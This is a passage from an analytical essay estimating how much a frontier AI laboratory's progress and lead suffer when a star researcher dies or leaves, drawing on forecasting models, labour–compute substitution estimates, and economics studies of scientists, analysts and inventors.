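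Kokotajlo and Lifland's earlier forecast suggests that the difference could be large. They guessed that research at a real company would go 2.5 times as fast if everyone became as good as its best researcher. In the survey, the all-best company was 6.25 times as fast as the all-median one, which implies that a real company is already about 2.5 times as fast as the all-median one. With σ = 0.42, the average researcher has only 9% more taste than the median, so if speed depended on average taste, a real company would be only 9% faster than the all-median one. The forecast's figure of 2.5 is a guess, and it also includes skill at carrying out experiments. But if it is even roughly right, the best people already have far more influence than an average gives them.

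In a laboratory of 1,000 researchers with the model's distribution of taste, the best researcher will typically have a taste of about 3.94 and the second-best about 3.48. The total for all 1,000 is about 1,094. If their contributions add up, losing the best person would reduce the laboratory's output by 3.94/1,094, or about 0.4%, which is a day or two of progress a year.

Now suppose the best person directs everything and the others carry out her plans. When she leaves, the second-best takes over, and the laboratory's taste falls from 3.94 to 3.48. The laboratory loses about 12% of its output, or some six weeks' work a year, which is more than 30 times the loss in the earlier case. The researchers are as unequal as before, and only the amount of authority the laboratory gives one of them has changed.

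Real laboratories are somewhere in between. If the ten best researchers each direct a tenth of the experiments and the eleventh-best replaces the one who leaves, the loss is about 4%.

The loss would be greater if researchers differed more. With σ = 1.5, losing a person who directs everything costs about 36%.

These losses affect only algorithmic progress. A laboratory also improves its models by training them with more compute, and it can keep buying chips no matter who leaves. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that about half of current progress comes from growth in training compute, so the overall delay is about half as long.

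| How the laboratory chooses experiments | Algorithmic progress lost, σ = 0.42 | Overall delay after a year | Algorithmic progress lost, σ = 1.5 | Overall delay after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 contribute separately, and nobody replaces the best | 0.4% | Less than a day | 5% | 9 days |
| Ten people direct a tenth each, and the eleventh-best steps in | 4% | 8 days | 17% | A month |
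| One person directs everything, and the second-best takes over | 12% | 3 weeks | 36% | 2 months |

The gap between the two leading laboratories has recently been about a month. With σ = 0.42, a laboratory that lost its best researcher would keep a one-month lead for more than a year under any of these arrangements. With σ = 1.5, it would lose the lead in about a year if ten people had shared the direction of its research, and in less than six months if one person had directed all of it.

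The smaller value of σ is probably closer to the truth, because 1.5 roughly fits everyone who publishes, and a frontier laboratory selects its staff far more carefully. One person is also very unlikely to choose every experiment at a company that runs thousands. But one person may well make the final call on a few decisions that affect everything, such as what goes into the final training run, and the bottom row of the table applies to those decisions.

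The 12% is typical, but it depends entirely on the gap between the best researcher and the second-best. By chance, some laboratories will have one person far ahead of everyone else. In about one laboratory in twenty, losing a person who directed everything would reduce progress by 30% or more, even with σ = 0.42. A laboratory can do better than the table suggests by hiring a replacement from outside.

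If the researcher joins a rival, the rival's gain depends on who already works there. A rival whose research director is just as good would gain nothing by giving her that job. If its director were only as good as the second-best person at her old laboratory, giving her the job would speed up the rival's algorithmic progress by about 13%.

The delay also stops growing eventually. In the AI Futures Model, ideas get harder to find as software improves, so a laboratory needs more and more research effort to keep up its pace. If research effort doubles every year, a laboratory with 12% less than it would otherwise have had reaches any given level of effort about ten weeks late, and its algorithms never fall further behind than that. With a 36% loss, the limit is almost eight months, far longer than most recent leads.

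### Can people and computing power replace each other?

A laboratory that loses a star researcher might make up for it by buying more chips, if chips can replace good judgement. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland give the example of land and water, which can't replace each other in growing wheat. With a hundredth of the water, a farmer will harvest far less wheat, but a hundred times as much water won't increase her harvest much. If researchers and compute are complements in the same way, a laboratory needs enough of both.

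Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to find out from the record of four laboratories. They collected 27 yearly observations between 2014 and 2024 from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Over that time, computing became much cheaper relative to wages. If the two are good substitutes, laboratories should have responded by using a lot more compute per employee. Whitfill and Wu therefore fitted the equation

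ln(K/H) = constant + E × ln(w/r)

where K is research compute, H is the number of employees, w is the average wage and r is the price of compute. E is the elasticity of substitution. Above 1, people and compute are substitutes, and below 1 they are complements.

They estimated E at 2.58, which means that when wages rose by 10% relative to the price of compute, laboratories used about 28% more compute per employee. By this estimate, people and compute are strong substitutes.

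But researchers may need larger experiments as models grow, because a method that works in a small model can fail in a large one. In a second version, Whitfill and Wu replaced compute with the number of experiments a laboratory can run near the size of its largest models:

experiments = x × (research compute / training compute)

Here x measures how well researchers can learn from smaller runs. If research compute equals training compute, a laboratory can run one full-size experiment, so x is 1. If its researchers can learn just as much from runs a thousandth of the size, x is 1,000.

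This version gave an estimate of −0.10. A negative elasticity makes no sense in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would make people and experiments perfect complements. The two versions disagree because models grew faster than chips became cheaper. The price of a calculation fell relative to wages, while the price of a full-size experiment rose. Laboratories kept using more compute per employee, so in the first version they seem to have bought more of something as it got cheaper, and in the second they seem to have accepted rising prices.

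The data can't settle which version is right. Whitfill and Wu didn't know how much compute the laboratories used for research, so they assumed it was a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. That makes the ratio in the second version the same for every laboratory in every year, so they acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong. The assumption also looks doubtful because Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024. The two use different categories of spending, but research compute could easily have been much more than a third of training compute.

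The first version has problems too. Its estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just on the side of complements, when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently. With only the data from 2020 onwards, it was 1.49, though they write that both results held up qualitatively in every check they tried. The headcounts also include people who don't do research.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls the findings inconclusive and proposes experiments and surveys of research managers that could provide better evidence. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats strong complementarity as an open possibility but leaves it out of its model. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* argues that researchers and compute are probably easier to substitute for each other in AI than inputs are in other industries. Even if they are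 complements, the limit may be far away. With ρ = −0.2 and equal weights, unlimited labour could speed up research about 30-fold before the shortage of compute stopped further gains.

Whitfill and Wu treat all employees as equally good, which is the biggest gap in their work for the question of who leads. Their second version suggests what a star might add. If she can learn as much from experiments half the usual size, the laboratory can run twice as many useful experiments on the same chips. That is especially valuable if ordinary researchers can't make up for a shortage of experiments. So even a finding that researchers and chips are perfect complements wouldn't show that stars are unimportant.

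Researchers' guesses give a rough idea of how much extra compute could make up for worse research judgement. In an informal Twitter poll of 185 people that Kokotajlo and Lifland cite, the median respondent thought that ten times as much compute would speed up their research by a factor between 1.2 and 2, towards the high end. If the factor is 2, and the same percentage increase in compute always gives the same percentage speedup, a laboratory could make up for a 12% loss of output with about 50% more experiment compute, and for a 36% loss with a little over four times as much. OpenAI's total computing power grew 4.5-fold in 2025. At that rate, the first increase would take just over three months and the second about a year. The laboratory would need this compute on top of what it already planned to buy, since its rivals are growing too. Many respondents also probably do research that needs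 much less compute than a frontier laboratory's.

### SlowCorp and NormalCorp

Greenblatt and Lifland use a thought experiment comparing two companies to estimate how much AI researchers could speed up progress. The comparison also tests the view that compute decides who leads in AI.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp |
|---|---|---|
| Time available | One week | One year |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 |
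| Quality of staff | All at the median of a frontier laboratory | A normal mixture, including some of the world's best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million |
| Total compute | 10 million H100-years | 10 million H100-years |

If total compute were all that mattered, the two companies would make equal progress. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieves in its week. Most people will probably agree that SlowCorp would do much worse, which is a good argument against the most extreme compute view. But SlowCorp's staff have about 260 times less total working time. If they still managed a tenth of NormalCorp's progress, compute would be making up for a great deal of missing labour.

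The main objection is that SlowCorp would fail for reasons that have little to do with the value of labour. It has 625,000 chips per researcher and no established way to use them. It couldn't complete an ordinary large training run, which takes more than a week. Companies that had always worked with so many chips and so little time would have developed different methods, such as training runs spread over far more chips and automatic searches through many settings at once. They would probably still be slower than NormalCorp, but nobody knows by how much.

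Greenblatt answers a similar worry by noting that the compute used in AI research has already grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012, so the field has worked with very different ratios of chips to people. But that growth took more than a decade, so researchers had time to adapt. The objection is strong enough that we can learn little from the guess of a tenth about how a laboratory would cope with a gradual change in its staff. The guess is more relevant to a sudden loss, when the people who remain have to keep using methods that suited the old team.

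SlowCorp also has less time than NormalCorp, fewer people and no stars. Greenblatt and Lifland mention that a few very good researchers may matter a lot while additional ones matter less, but their comparison can't separate this from the effect of having only a week. A cleaner test would keep the 4,000 people and the full year, and reduce everyone above the median to the median. By Kokotajlo and Lifland's figures, that company would be about 2.5 times slower than a normal one. But that slowdown comes from removing the advantages of 2,000 people at once, and a rival can seldom hire away more than a few of them at a time.

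## What happens when a leading scientist dies or is expelled

The estimates so far of how much losing its best researcher would hurt a laboratory come from models and small surveys. Economists have measured similar losses in universities and among inventors by following the people who remained after a colleague died young or was forced out by a government.

Sudden deaths offer a better natural experiment for measuring a star scientist's effect on her collaborators than ordinary breakups do, because a fatal heart attack or car crash has nothing to do with how well the survivors' research is going. People often stop working together for a reason that also affects their output, such as a failed project or a move into management. Comparing scientists who work with a star to those who don't would also be misleading. Good researchers seek one another out, so a star's coauthors would probably publish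 more than most people even if she contributed nothing to their work.

### What a star's coauthors lose

*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) applied this idea to US medical research. It listed 10,349 elite life scientists, about 5% of the profession, who met at least one of seven criteria, such as very high citation counts or membership of the National Academy of Sciences. Between 1979 and 2003, 248 of them died at 67 or younger while still active in research. The study excluded 136 whose deaths their colleagues could have foreseen, leaving 112. On average, these 112 scientists died at 57 and had published about 140 papers.

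These stars had written papers with 5,267 other US medical faculty members. Azoulay and colleagues matched each of 5,064 of these coauthors with a scientist at a similar career stage who had a similar publication record and had worked about as much and as recently with a star who was still alive. They compared how the two groups' output changed after the death, giving more weight to papers in journals whose articles receive more citations.

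The bereaved coauthors' output fell by about 8% relative to that of their matches, or about 5% excluding papers written with the star. Grief is an unlikely explanation, because the loss grew over time, became statistically clear only after three or four years and showed no sign of recovery. Azoulay and colleagues also assigned made-up dates of death to the matched group and found no effect, which suggests that their method doesn't produce such declines by itself.

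People who had written ten or more papers with the star lost no more than people who had written one or two, as far as the data show. This counts against the explanation that the star had been doing a part of the work on joint projects that nobody else could do, because the closest collaborators should then have suffered most. Most of the collaborations were dormant anyway, with an average of nine years since the last joint paper.

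Stars might also help their coauthors get money. Most US medical researchers depend on grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), where panels of scientists judge the applications. If access to funding explained the decline, coauthors should have lost more when the star had recently sat on one of those panels or had held especially large grants. Azoulay and colleagues found neither pattern, and the stars' former students didn't lose more than other coauthors. They couldn't test whether stars had influenced journal editors for their coauthors, so some version of this explanation may still be true.

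The results best fit the explanation that coauthors lost a source of ideas. The estimates imply that the quarter of coauthors whose research topics overlapped most with the star's lost about 17% of their output, while the rest lost about 6%. Coauthors of the most cited stars seem to have lost about 11%, against 3% for the others, although that difference could be due to chance. Working at the same institution as the star made no difference. Azoulay and colleagues call their evidence for this explanation circumstantial. If they are right, the coauthors lost something close to research taste, because the star had regularly shown them what was worth trying in their own research.

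The 5% loss adds up because the average star in the sample had 47 of these coauthors. If each lost 5% of the work they did without her, together they lost what two or three of them would have produced. That is more than the star's own output, since she had published about 1.6 times as many papers as her average coauthor.

In a laboratory of 1,000 similar researchers, the direct and indirect losses together would slow progress by about 0.4%, and the laboratory would take about 20 years to fall a month behind. But a research leader at an AI company may influence far more than 47 people. If all 1,000 researchers depended on her ideas as much as the most affected quarter of coauthors did, losing her would slow progress by 17%, and the laboratory would fall a month behind in six months.

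A star's death affected coauthors after a delay. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that coauthors took time to use up the star's last insights, and that many felt the star's absence only when they next applied for a grant, typically every three to five years. AI researchers work on much shorter cycles, so they might feel the loss sooner. If they didn't, a laboratory that lost its best researcher would have plenty of time to find another before its progress slowed noticeably.

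A star's publication record may also understate what her colleagues lose when she dies or leaves. The economist Alexander Oettl identified helpful scientists by looking at whom others thanked in the acknowledgements of immunology papers. *Peer Effects in Science* (Waldinger, 2009) reports that an early version of Oettl's study found large losses among coauthors when the scientist who died had been very productive, and also when coauthors had considered him very helpful. An AI laboratory that judged researchers only by their own results could overlook such a helpful colleague until she left.

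### What happens to the star's field

Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, examined how such deaths affect a whole field, including scientists who never worked with the star. They studied 452 elite life scientists who died while still active in research. Only 185 died suddenly, but the main results held in separate analyses of sudden and expected deaths.

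Azoulay and colleagues used a search algorithm to find papers closely related to each one that a star had published as head of a laboratory in the five years before death. The algorithm matched papers mainly by their titles, abstracts and keywords, which produced 3,076 narrow subfields. The researchers compared these with 31,142 subfields in which similar stars were still alive, and left the stars' own papers out of the counts.

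After a star died, former coauthors published 20.7% less in the subfield than they otherwise would have, while everyone else published 8.6% more. Coauthors had been writing only about 11% of the papers, so the smaller percentage rise among everyone else made up for their decline. The total number of papers rose by about 5%, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. The coauthors' decline is much larger here than in the earlier study, perhaps partly because some of them moved to other topics, where this count would miss their work.

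Most of the additional papers came from people who had hardly worked in the subfield before. They took up its central questions but drew on newer research from elsewhere and mostly didn't build on the star's papers. The increase was largest among papers that later became very highly cited.

Very few of the stars could have kept outsiders out directly. In the five years before death, only three of the 452 had sat on an NIH grant panel, and another three had edited a journal. Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a leading figure in the star's own field. More outsiders entered when the star who died was more eminent. They seemed less willing to enter when the star's former coauthors controlled a lot of the funding, though the evidence for that is weaker.

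The two studies are compatible, because people who had relied on the star's ideas published less, while people with different ideas took the opportunity to publish more.

A company can't count on recovering as a field does, because its own staff or new hires must take up the lost scientist's questions, whereas in a field anyone can. If the people who take them up work for a rival, the field may be as productive as before while the company loses its lead to that rival.

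On the other hand, a research leader at an AI laboratory can block other people's ideas much more directly than these scientists could, because she helps decide who gets chips. If colleagues with good ideas have been waiting for chips, her departure might even help the laboratory. That is most likely when progress on her own approach is slowing. In the study, the subfields that grew most after a star's death were those where the star's research had already been slowing.

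But while the newcomers wrote more papers in the dead star's subfield, they wrote fewer in others, so their total output didn't increase. A laboratory that gave the star's chips to people with different ideas would likewise have to take those people off their previous work.

### When an ordinary inventor dies

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang expected the death of a "humdrum" scientist to do much less damage than that of a star. In *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation* (2018), Jaravel, Petkova and Bell studied the deaths of ordinary inventors. They linked US patents to tax records and identified 4,714 inventors who had died at 60 or younger. These inventors had applied for an average of only 2.5 patents by the time they died.

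Jaravel and colleagues matched each deceased inventor with a living one who was born in the same year and had applied for the same number of patents. They then compared 14,150 co-inventors of the deceased with 13,350 co-inventors of the living matches. They didn't know the causes of death, but the results held when they left out inventors who had ever claimed tax deductions for high medical expenses.

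Eight years after an inventor's death, the surviving co-inventors produced 15% less than they otherwise would have, counting each patent by the citations it later received. They also earned about $7,000, or 4%, less a year.

Averaged over all the years after the death, the decline was about 9% for ordinary inventors and 8% for stars. The 15% figure for inventors is higher because it applies to the eighth year, after the loss had been growing for a long time. Estimates for stars also vary. According to Jaravel and colleagues, Oettl's published study (2012) found a 16% decline after the deaths of star immunologists.

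The averages are still surprisingly similar, given how much more distinguished the stars were. The survivors' working lives explain much of this.

| | Coauthors of stars | Co-inventors of ordinary inventors |
|---|---|---|
| Average record of the person who died | 140 papers | 2.5 patent applications |
| Share of the survivor's earlier work done with that person | About 3% | About 55% |
| Average fall in output | 8% | 9% |
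| Average fall, leaving out work done with that person | 5% | 3–4% |
| Survivors studied per death | 47 | 3 |

Losing the partner in half of one's work is a serious setback even if the partner was ordinary. The star's coauthors had written only about one paper in thirty with her, yet their output fell by almost as much. A star's death also caused a larger drop in the work survivors did independently, and it affected many more people. An ordinary inventor's death reduced the independent work of three people by 3–4% each, a total of about a tenth of one person's output. For a star, the same calculation gives two and a half people's output. Papers and patents aren't the same thing, so these totals are only roughly comparable, but the choice of measure can't easily explain a 25-fold difference.

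Jaravel and colleagues also found larger losses when the person who died had earned more, and much larger losses when that person was in the top 2% by citations. Stars therefore matter more among inventors too. But the loss was still substantial when both partners had earned about the same, so it doesn't come only from junior people losing a brilliant senior colleague.

Their explanation is team-specific capital, which Mollick also suspected in game companies. It might come from two people happening to suit each other, or it might build up as they learn to work together. Inventors who had many others in the same specialty nearby found new partners sooner but lost just as much, although they should have recovered better if the capital depended on a good match. The loss also grew with the time since the pair's first joint patent application, and four more years roughly doubled the average loss.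 This suggests that partners mostly build this capital over the years, so a company can't restore it by hiring someone equally skilled.

People who worked for the same employer as the deceased but had never patented with him lost nothing. They even patented slightly more, perhaps because his death opened up promotions or freed resources. Jaravel and colleagues also found that the loss to co-inventors was about as large when one partner worked at a university and the other at a company. The capital therefore seems to belong to the people rather than to the organisation.

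This supports only part of the view that teams decide who leads. Particular partnerships are valuable and hard to replace, but they usually involve a few people, and the rest of the organisation carries on without them. A frontier laboratory could easily survive the end of one such partnership, but it would have more trouble if one of the few people who decide what goes into the final training run died after ten years of working with the others.

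### Expelled scientists and bombed buildings

In April 1933, two months after taking power, the Nazi government passed a law to remove Jews and political opponents from the civil service, which included most German professors. Within about a year, the universities had dismissed 13.6% of their physicists, 13.1% of their chemists and 18.3% of their mathematicians. Those who lost their posts or left included Albert Einstein and John von Neumann. Some departments lost several people and others lost none, for reasons that had little to do with how productive the remaining scientists were.

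Waldinger followed all the physicists, chemists and mathematicians at Germany's 33 universities from 1925 to 1938. When a coauthor of average quality was dismissed, a scientist's output fell by about 13% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry, and it fell by more when the coauthor was better. Mathematicians had too few coauthors for the comparison. The dismissal affected only scientists who had published with the coauthor in the previous four years, but in the study of American stars it made little difference how recent the collaboration was.

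Waldinger was surprised to find that colleagues in the same department who hadn't written papers with the dismissed scientists were no less productive afterward. This held even when he looked only at people with the same specialty, such as theoretical physicists. In the published version, *Peer effects in science* (2012), he concludes that even very high-quality scientists didn't make their local colleagues more productive.

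A few years later, Allied bombers destroyed many of Germany's university buildings and missed others, which let Waldinger compare the loss of people with the loss of facilities. He summarises the results in *Invest in brains, not buildings, to raise scientific output and impact* (2012) and presents them in full in *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2016). The study covers departments in Germany and Austria.

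Losing 10% of its scientists reduced a department's output by about 0.2 standard deviations in the short run, while losing 10% of its buildings reduced it by about 0.05. If departments' output followed a bell curve, an average department would fall from the 50th percentile to the 42nd after losing the scientists, but only to the 48th after losing the buildings. The bombed departments had recovered by 1961, but those that lost scientists still produced less almost 50 years after losing them.

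Dismissing stars did by far the most damage, because stars attract other successful scientists. This is compatible with the finding that stars don't make their colleagues more productive, because a department's output can fall a long way even if everyone who stays is as productive as before. Suppose a department has a star who publishes ten papers a year and nine other scientists who publish three each, for a total of 37. If the star leaves, the others still publish 27. Hiring another ordinary scientist raises the total to 30, which is still almost a fifth lower than before.

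Suppose the star would also have recruited three scientists, each publishing five papers a year, as others retired. Without her, the department fills those posts with people who publish three each, and loses another six papers a year. Its weaker staff then make it less attractive to the next generation. The study of colleagues couldn't detect this, because it measured the output of people already there and ended in 1938.

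An AI company that lost its star researcher could lose recruits in the same way, and a rival that hired the star might also get the next ten good applicants. But this process took decades in Germany, where universities appointed people slowly. It would have to happen much faster in AI to affect who leads, which is plausible because AI researchers change jobs so often.

Comparing the loss of 10% of the people with the loss of 10% of the buildings isn't entirely fair, because the two may not cost the same to repair. A theoretical physicist can also do a lot with little equipment, whereas AI researchers use their laboratory's chips every day. In the AI Futures Model, with equal weights on labour and compute, losing 10% of experiment compute reduces research effort by about 3.4%, and losing 10% of the programmers reduces it by about 2.6%. These figures rest on the forecasters' guesses and assume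 that the remaining staff have the same average research taste as before, but they are far from the four-to-one ratio in German science.

The difference in how long the losses lasted probably applies to AI better than that ratio does. A university can rebuild a laboratory to the same standard, and a company can replace lost chips with newer and better ones, but neither can replace a scientist like Einstein if nobody comparable is looking for a job.

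### Science that needs expensive equipment

These studies measure what people lose when a colleague dies or is expelled, which is only part of what she contributed. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang point out that a full account would include the benefits she brought while alive, which no experiment could measure. For the question of who leads, though, the loss matters more than the total contribution, because a laboratory keeps the methods it has already learned from her. Death also differs from resignation, since a star who resigns can take her knowledge to a competitor.

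Most of the evidence is about research that a small group could do with ordinary equipment. Waldinger warns that science now relies much more on expensive equipment such as particle accelerators, so it isn't clear how far his results should guide policy today. In AI, the equivalent of that equipment is training compute. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang also wanted further research on fields that depend heavily on equipment, because people there may have different reasons and opportunities to collaborate.

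Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin expect that when research needs costly, specialised equipment, the rules for using it will favour insiders as successors to the star. They looked for this in subfields with many large clinical trials, the closest match to equipment-heavy research in their data. A star's death had about the same effect there as elsewhere, but the estimates are imprecise because these were only a tenth of the subfields. They also leave open whether their findings apply to industrial research, where companies choose problems partly based on market demand.

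If lack of equipment keeps newcomers out, a field would recover more slowly from the death of a leading scientist in AI than in medicine. A biologist with a new idea could use her existing laboratory and next grant to move into the star's subfield, but an AI researcher outside the large companies can't test an idea at full scale unless one of them gives her the chips.

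## What happens when a leading researcher changes employer

When a scientist resigns, her employer loses her work and her colleagues lose her ideas, as they would if she died, but a competitor may gain both. How much it gains depends on portability, the share of a person's performance that survives a change of employer. If most of it survives, a company can buy a lead by hiring the right people. If little does, hiring them away can slow a rival down but won't speed up the company's own research much.

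### Star analysts who changed banks

Much of the evidence on whether stars perform as well after changing employer comes from Wall Street, where investment banks employ analysts to study the companies in one industry and advise investors on their shares. *The Risky Business of Hiring Stars* (Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria, 2004) followed 1,052 star analysts at 78 US banks from 1988 to 1996. It counted an analyst as a star if *Institutional Investor* magazine, which polls fund managers, ranked her among the top four in her industry in any of those years. Fewer than 5% of analysts made the list in 1996, and stars earned between $2 million and $5 million a year.

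When star Wall Street analysts changed employers, their performance fell by about 20% on average, and it was still below its old level five years later. This happened even though most of them stayed in New York, covered the same industry and served the same clients. Of the people interviewed on Wall Street, 85% thought that an analyst's performance didn't depend on her bank. Results varied a lot, and only 46% of the stars who moved did poorly in the first year.

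Groysberg, Lee and Nanda (2008) report in *Can They Take It With Them?* that performance fell most for star analysts who moved alone or went to a weaker bank. Stars who moved between equally capable banks did worse for two years and then recovered. Those who went to a stronger bank or brought colleagues along showed no significant decline. The obvious explanation is that the stars' performance had depended partly on their bank. One analyst who left Merrill Lynch for a smaller bank spent three days trying to get information that his old assistant could have found in less than an hour.

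Groysberg and colleagues found that stars who moved to a stronger bank did no better than before, though they should have improved if a bank's resources matter so much. They may have had little room to rise, because the list has only four places and an analyst in first place can only stay there or drop. Rivals are also most likely to want an analyst when her reputation is at its peak, so some stars would have slipped even without moving. Comparing them with stars who stayed deals with only part of this problem, because a bank may let analysts go when it can see that their best years are ending.

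The rankings also reflect more than the quality of analysis, because fund managers judged analysts partly on responsiveness and service, which depend on the bank's sales staff. An analyst's skill at picking shares may therefore have declined less than her ranking did when she changed banks.

Even if AI researchers lost a fifth of their performance when they moved, this would do little to protect a leading laboratory. If a rival speeds up by as much as the laboratory slows down, a change of a little over 8% on each side erases a one-month lead in six months. If the rival gains only 80% as much, the laboratory would have to slow by 9.3% to lose its lead in the same time.

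### Separating inventors from their companies

Patents seem to show that people matter far more than their employers. Bhaskarabhatla, Cabral and colleagues (2021), in *Are Inventors or Firms the Engines of Innovation?*, analysed 37 years of US patents. They estimate that differences between inventors explain 5 to 10 times as much of the variation in inventors' output as differences between companies do. Their 2017 draft, *Human Capital, Firm Capabilities, and Innovation*, put the ratio at 4 to 5. The final version covers more than 700,000 inventors at 2,500 listed companies, according to NYU Stern's *Why Are Workers at Some Companies More Innovative Than Others?*

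Their method depends on people who change jobs. In its simplest form, it fits the equation

log of output = inventor + company + year + chance

where the inventor term stays with a person for life and the company term applies to everyone who works there. If nobody ever moved, the two would be impossible to separate, because a productive inventor at a productive company could owe her success to either. Suppose Ann produces four patents a year at company A and three after she moves to company B. Her move suggests that A makes people a third more productive than B does. Carl has always worked at B, where he produces 1.5 patents a year. Ann is therefore twice as productive as Carl, and A accounts for the rest of the difference between them when she worked there. With thousands of movers, the good and bad luck of individuals should largely cancel out.

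The error won't cancel out if people move for reasons connected to their work. If inventors tend to join successful companies just as their own careers are taking off, the equation will overstate the companies' effect, because some of the improvement would have happened anyway. The equation also assumes that a good company helps everyone by the same percentage, so it can't account for a researcher who does well with one group and poorly with another.

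A different problem is that short records make inventors look more important relative to companies than they are, unless researchers correct for chance. If all inventors were equally able and each had patents from four years, their four-year averages would still differ by chance, and about a quarter of the year-to-year variation would look like a difference between people. Chance affects the estimates for companies less because the average company in the study had about 280 inventors.

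More recent evidence suggests that chance isn't the main explanation. Jin, Kermani and colleagues (2026) used a measure of fit that penalises an equation for each extra term. Place, field, year and company size explained 5.5% of the variation in citations to inventors' patents. Adding a term for each inventor raised this to 27.1%, and then adding a term for each company, along with finer local controls, raised it to 27.8%. The last increase understates the company's share, because the inventor terms already capture most of what a company contributes to people who never leave it. Nearly three quarters of the variation remains unexplained.

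The ratio of between 5 and 10 also compares individual inventors, whereas the question of who leads in AI is about whole companies. Suppose the true ratio is 10. The typical difference between two inventors is then about 3.2 times (the square root of 10) the typical difference that companies make. If each company hired 1,000 inventors at random, its stars and weak performers would largely average out. The typical difference in average ability between two companies would be only about a tenth of the difference that the companies themselves make, so the better-run company would nearly always win.

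NYU Stern reports that highly talented inventors are drawn to companies that already employ people like them. Individual talent can explain why one company outperforms another only to the extent that talented people gather in the same place. The study is therefore good evidence that talent density matters, but much weaker evidence that any single inventor decides which company is ahead.

### Why analysts and inventors look so different

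The two studies contradict each other less than they seem to, because Groysberg and colleagues measured how much stars lose by moving, while Bhaskarabhatla and colleagues measured how much inventors of every kind differ. Suppose a star inventor produces ten times as much as an ordinary one and loses a fifth of her output when she moves. She still produces eight times as much as the ordinary inventor, so most of the difference between them stays with her when she changes employer.

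The jobs are different too. An analyst needs salespeople to bring her ideas to clients, and clients decide her ranking. Groysberg and colleagues cite a study of 2,086 mutual fund managers that attributed 30% of a fund's performance to the manager and 70% to the institution, almost the reverse of the result for inventors. In American football, too, whether a star can repeat his performance for a new team sometimes depends on the nature of the job, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *When ‘Stars’ Migrate, Do They Still Perform Like Stars?*

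An AI researcher uses her employer's chips and internal software every day, so in that respect she may be closer to the analysts. Her research taste should transfer better, at least until the methods she knows go out of date. She can use what she remembers about expensive failed experiments from her first day at the new employer, if the law and her contract allow it.

### What a star brings to a new employer

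A company that hires a star also hopes she will improve the people around her. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2017), in *How stars matter*, tested this on 140 university departments of evolutionary biology, which published 149,947 papers between 1980 and 2008. They compared how departments changed after a star arrived with how departments that hadn't hired one changed over the same period.

Output per scientist rose by 46% after the star arrived. The star's own papers are unlikely to explain all of that increase, because a newcomer joining a department of 20 and publishing five times as much as the average colleague would raise output per scientist by only 19%. In an earlier version of the study, which covered 255 departments, total output rose by 54%, and the star's own work wasn't the main reason, according to Business Insider's *Here's Why Hiring A Star Performer Lifts Up An Entire Organization*.

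The scientists already in the department did not become more productive overall after the star arrived. Those working on topics related to the star's produced more, but the others produced less, perhaps because money and posts went to the star's area. Most of the department's improvement came from later recruits. Their average quality rose by more than 64% after the star's arrival, with the largest effect at universities that weren't highly ranked. Waldinger found that German departments that lost stars then struggled to attract other good scientists.

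Agrawal and colleagues are cautious about saying that the star causes a department's improvement. A department that has just received a large donation can afford both a star and better junior staff, and a star may choose a department because it's already improving. The study's extra tests were consistent with a real effect but couldn't rule out these explanations.

They also note that the gains look like a redistribution. A department that attracts better recruits takes them from others, so science as a whole may gain little. This makes hiring a star more attractive to an AI company, because its lead is relative and a rival's loss helps as much as its own gain. However, a laboratory gets this benefit only if it has open posts and enough chips for the people it hires.

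In a study described by IESE, a business school, the arrival of a star analyst lowered the performance of the analysts already at the bank, and more so when the star's status was higher. The knowledge the star shared didn't make up for the resources she took. Groysberg and colleagues found that senior managers gave new stars more resources than they gave equally successful long-time employees, who became bitter. But some stars do help their colleagues. Agrawal and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Kehoe and Tzabbar in which co-workers gained most from stars who had broad expertise and collaborated often.

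When a bank announced that it had hired a star, its shares fell by 0.74% on average, which cost shareholders about $24 million. That is roughly five to twelve years of a star's pay, so the star's salary alone can't explain the fall. Groysberg and colleagues think investors saw the news as the start of a hiring spree. In at least one case it was, as the bank hired 20 executives within six months of recruiting a star.

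### What the old employer loses

When a leading researcher leaves, her company may lose less than the studies of sudden deaths suggest. Poege, Gaessler and colleagues (2022), in *Filling the Gap*, studied 845 unexpected deaths among inventors in Germany. Like Jaravel and colleagues, they found that surviving co-inventors became less productive, but there was no such decline among those who worked for the same employer as the deceased. These colleagues were also more likely to be promoted and less likely to leave. The paper proposes that a company needs somebody to continue the work, so it offers the remaining collaborators more resources and better conditions. A frontier AI laboratory could do this quickly by giving them the computing chips that the departing researcher had been using.

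Former colleagues can even benefit when a researcher moves away, because they can still talk to her. Sharoni (2023), in *The Effect of Inventor Mobility on Network Productivity*, identified 49,902 US inventors who moved to another location and matched their co-inventors with similar people whose collaborators had stayed. The movers' co-inventors applied for about 9% more patents a year, and their citations rose by almost 15%.

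The mover's co-inventors seem to have gained access to new people and information. Before the move, 4.4% of them had a collaborator in the mover's destination. Afterwards 19.6% did, and 11.3% had one other than the mover. Co-inventors who already had contacts there gained nothing measurable.

Some of these inventors only moved to another office of the same company, where sharing ideas is easy. A researcher who leaves OpenAI for Anthropic can't freely discuss unpublished methods with her old team, so her old lab will probably get much less help from her.

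The old employer may also lose more people. In the early 1990s, Lehman Brothers' research department ranked first on Wall Street under its director, Jack Rivkin, although it paid analysts 25% to 30% less than its rivals. Rivkin left in 1992. In the 15 months to June 1995, 30 of the department's 72 analysts resigned, including 15 stars. These resignations began more than a year after he left, so other changes at the bank may have contributed. But they fit Mollick's finding that managers can matter as much as the people who have the ideas.

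### When colleagues move together

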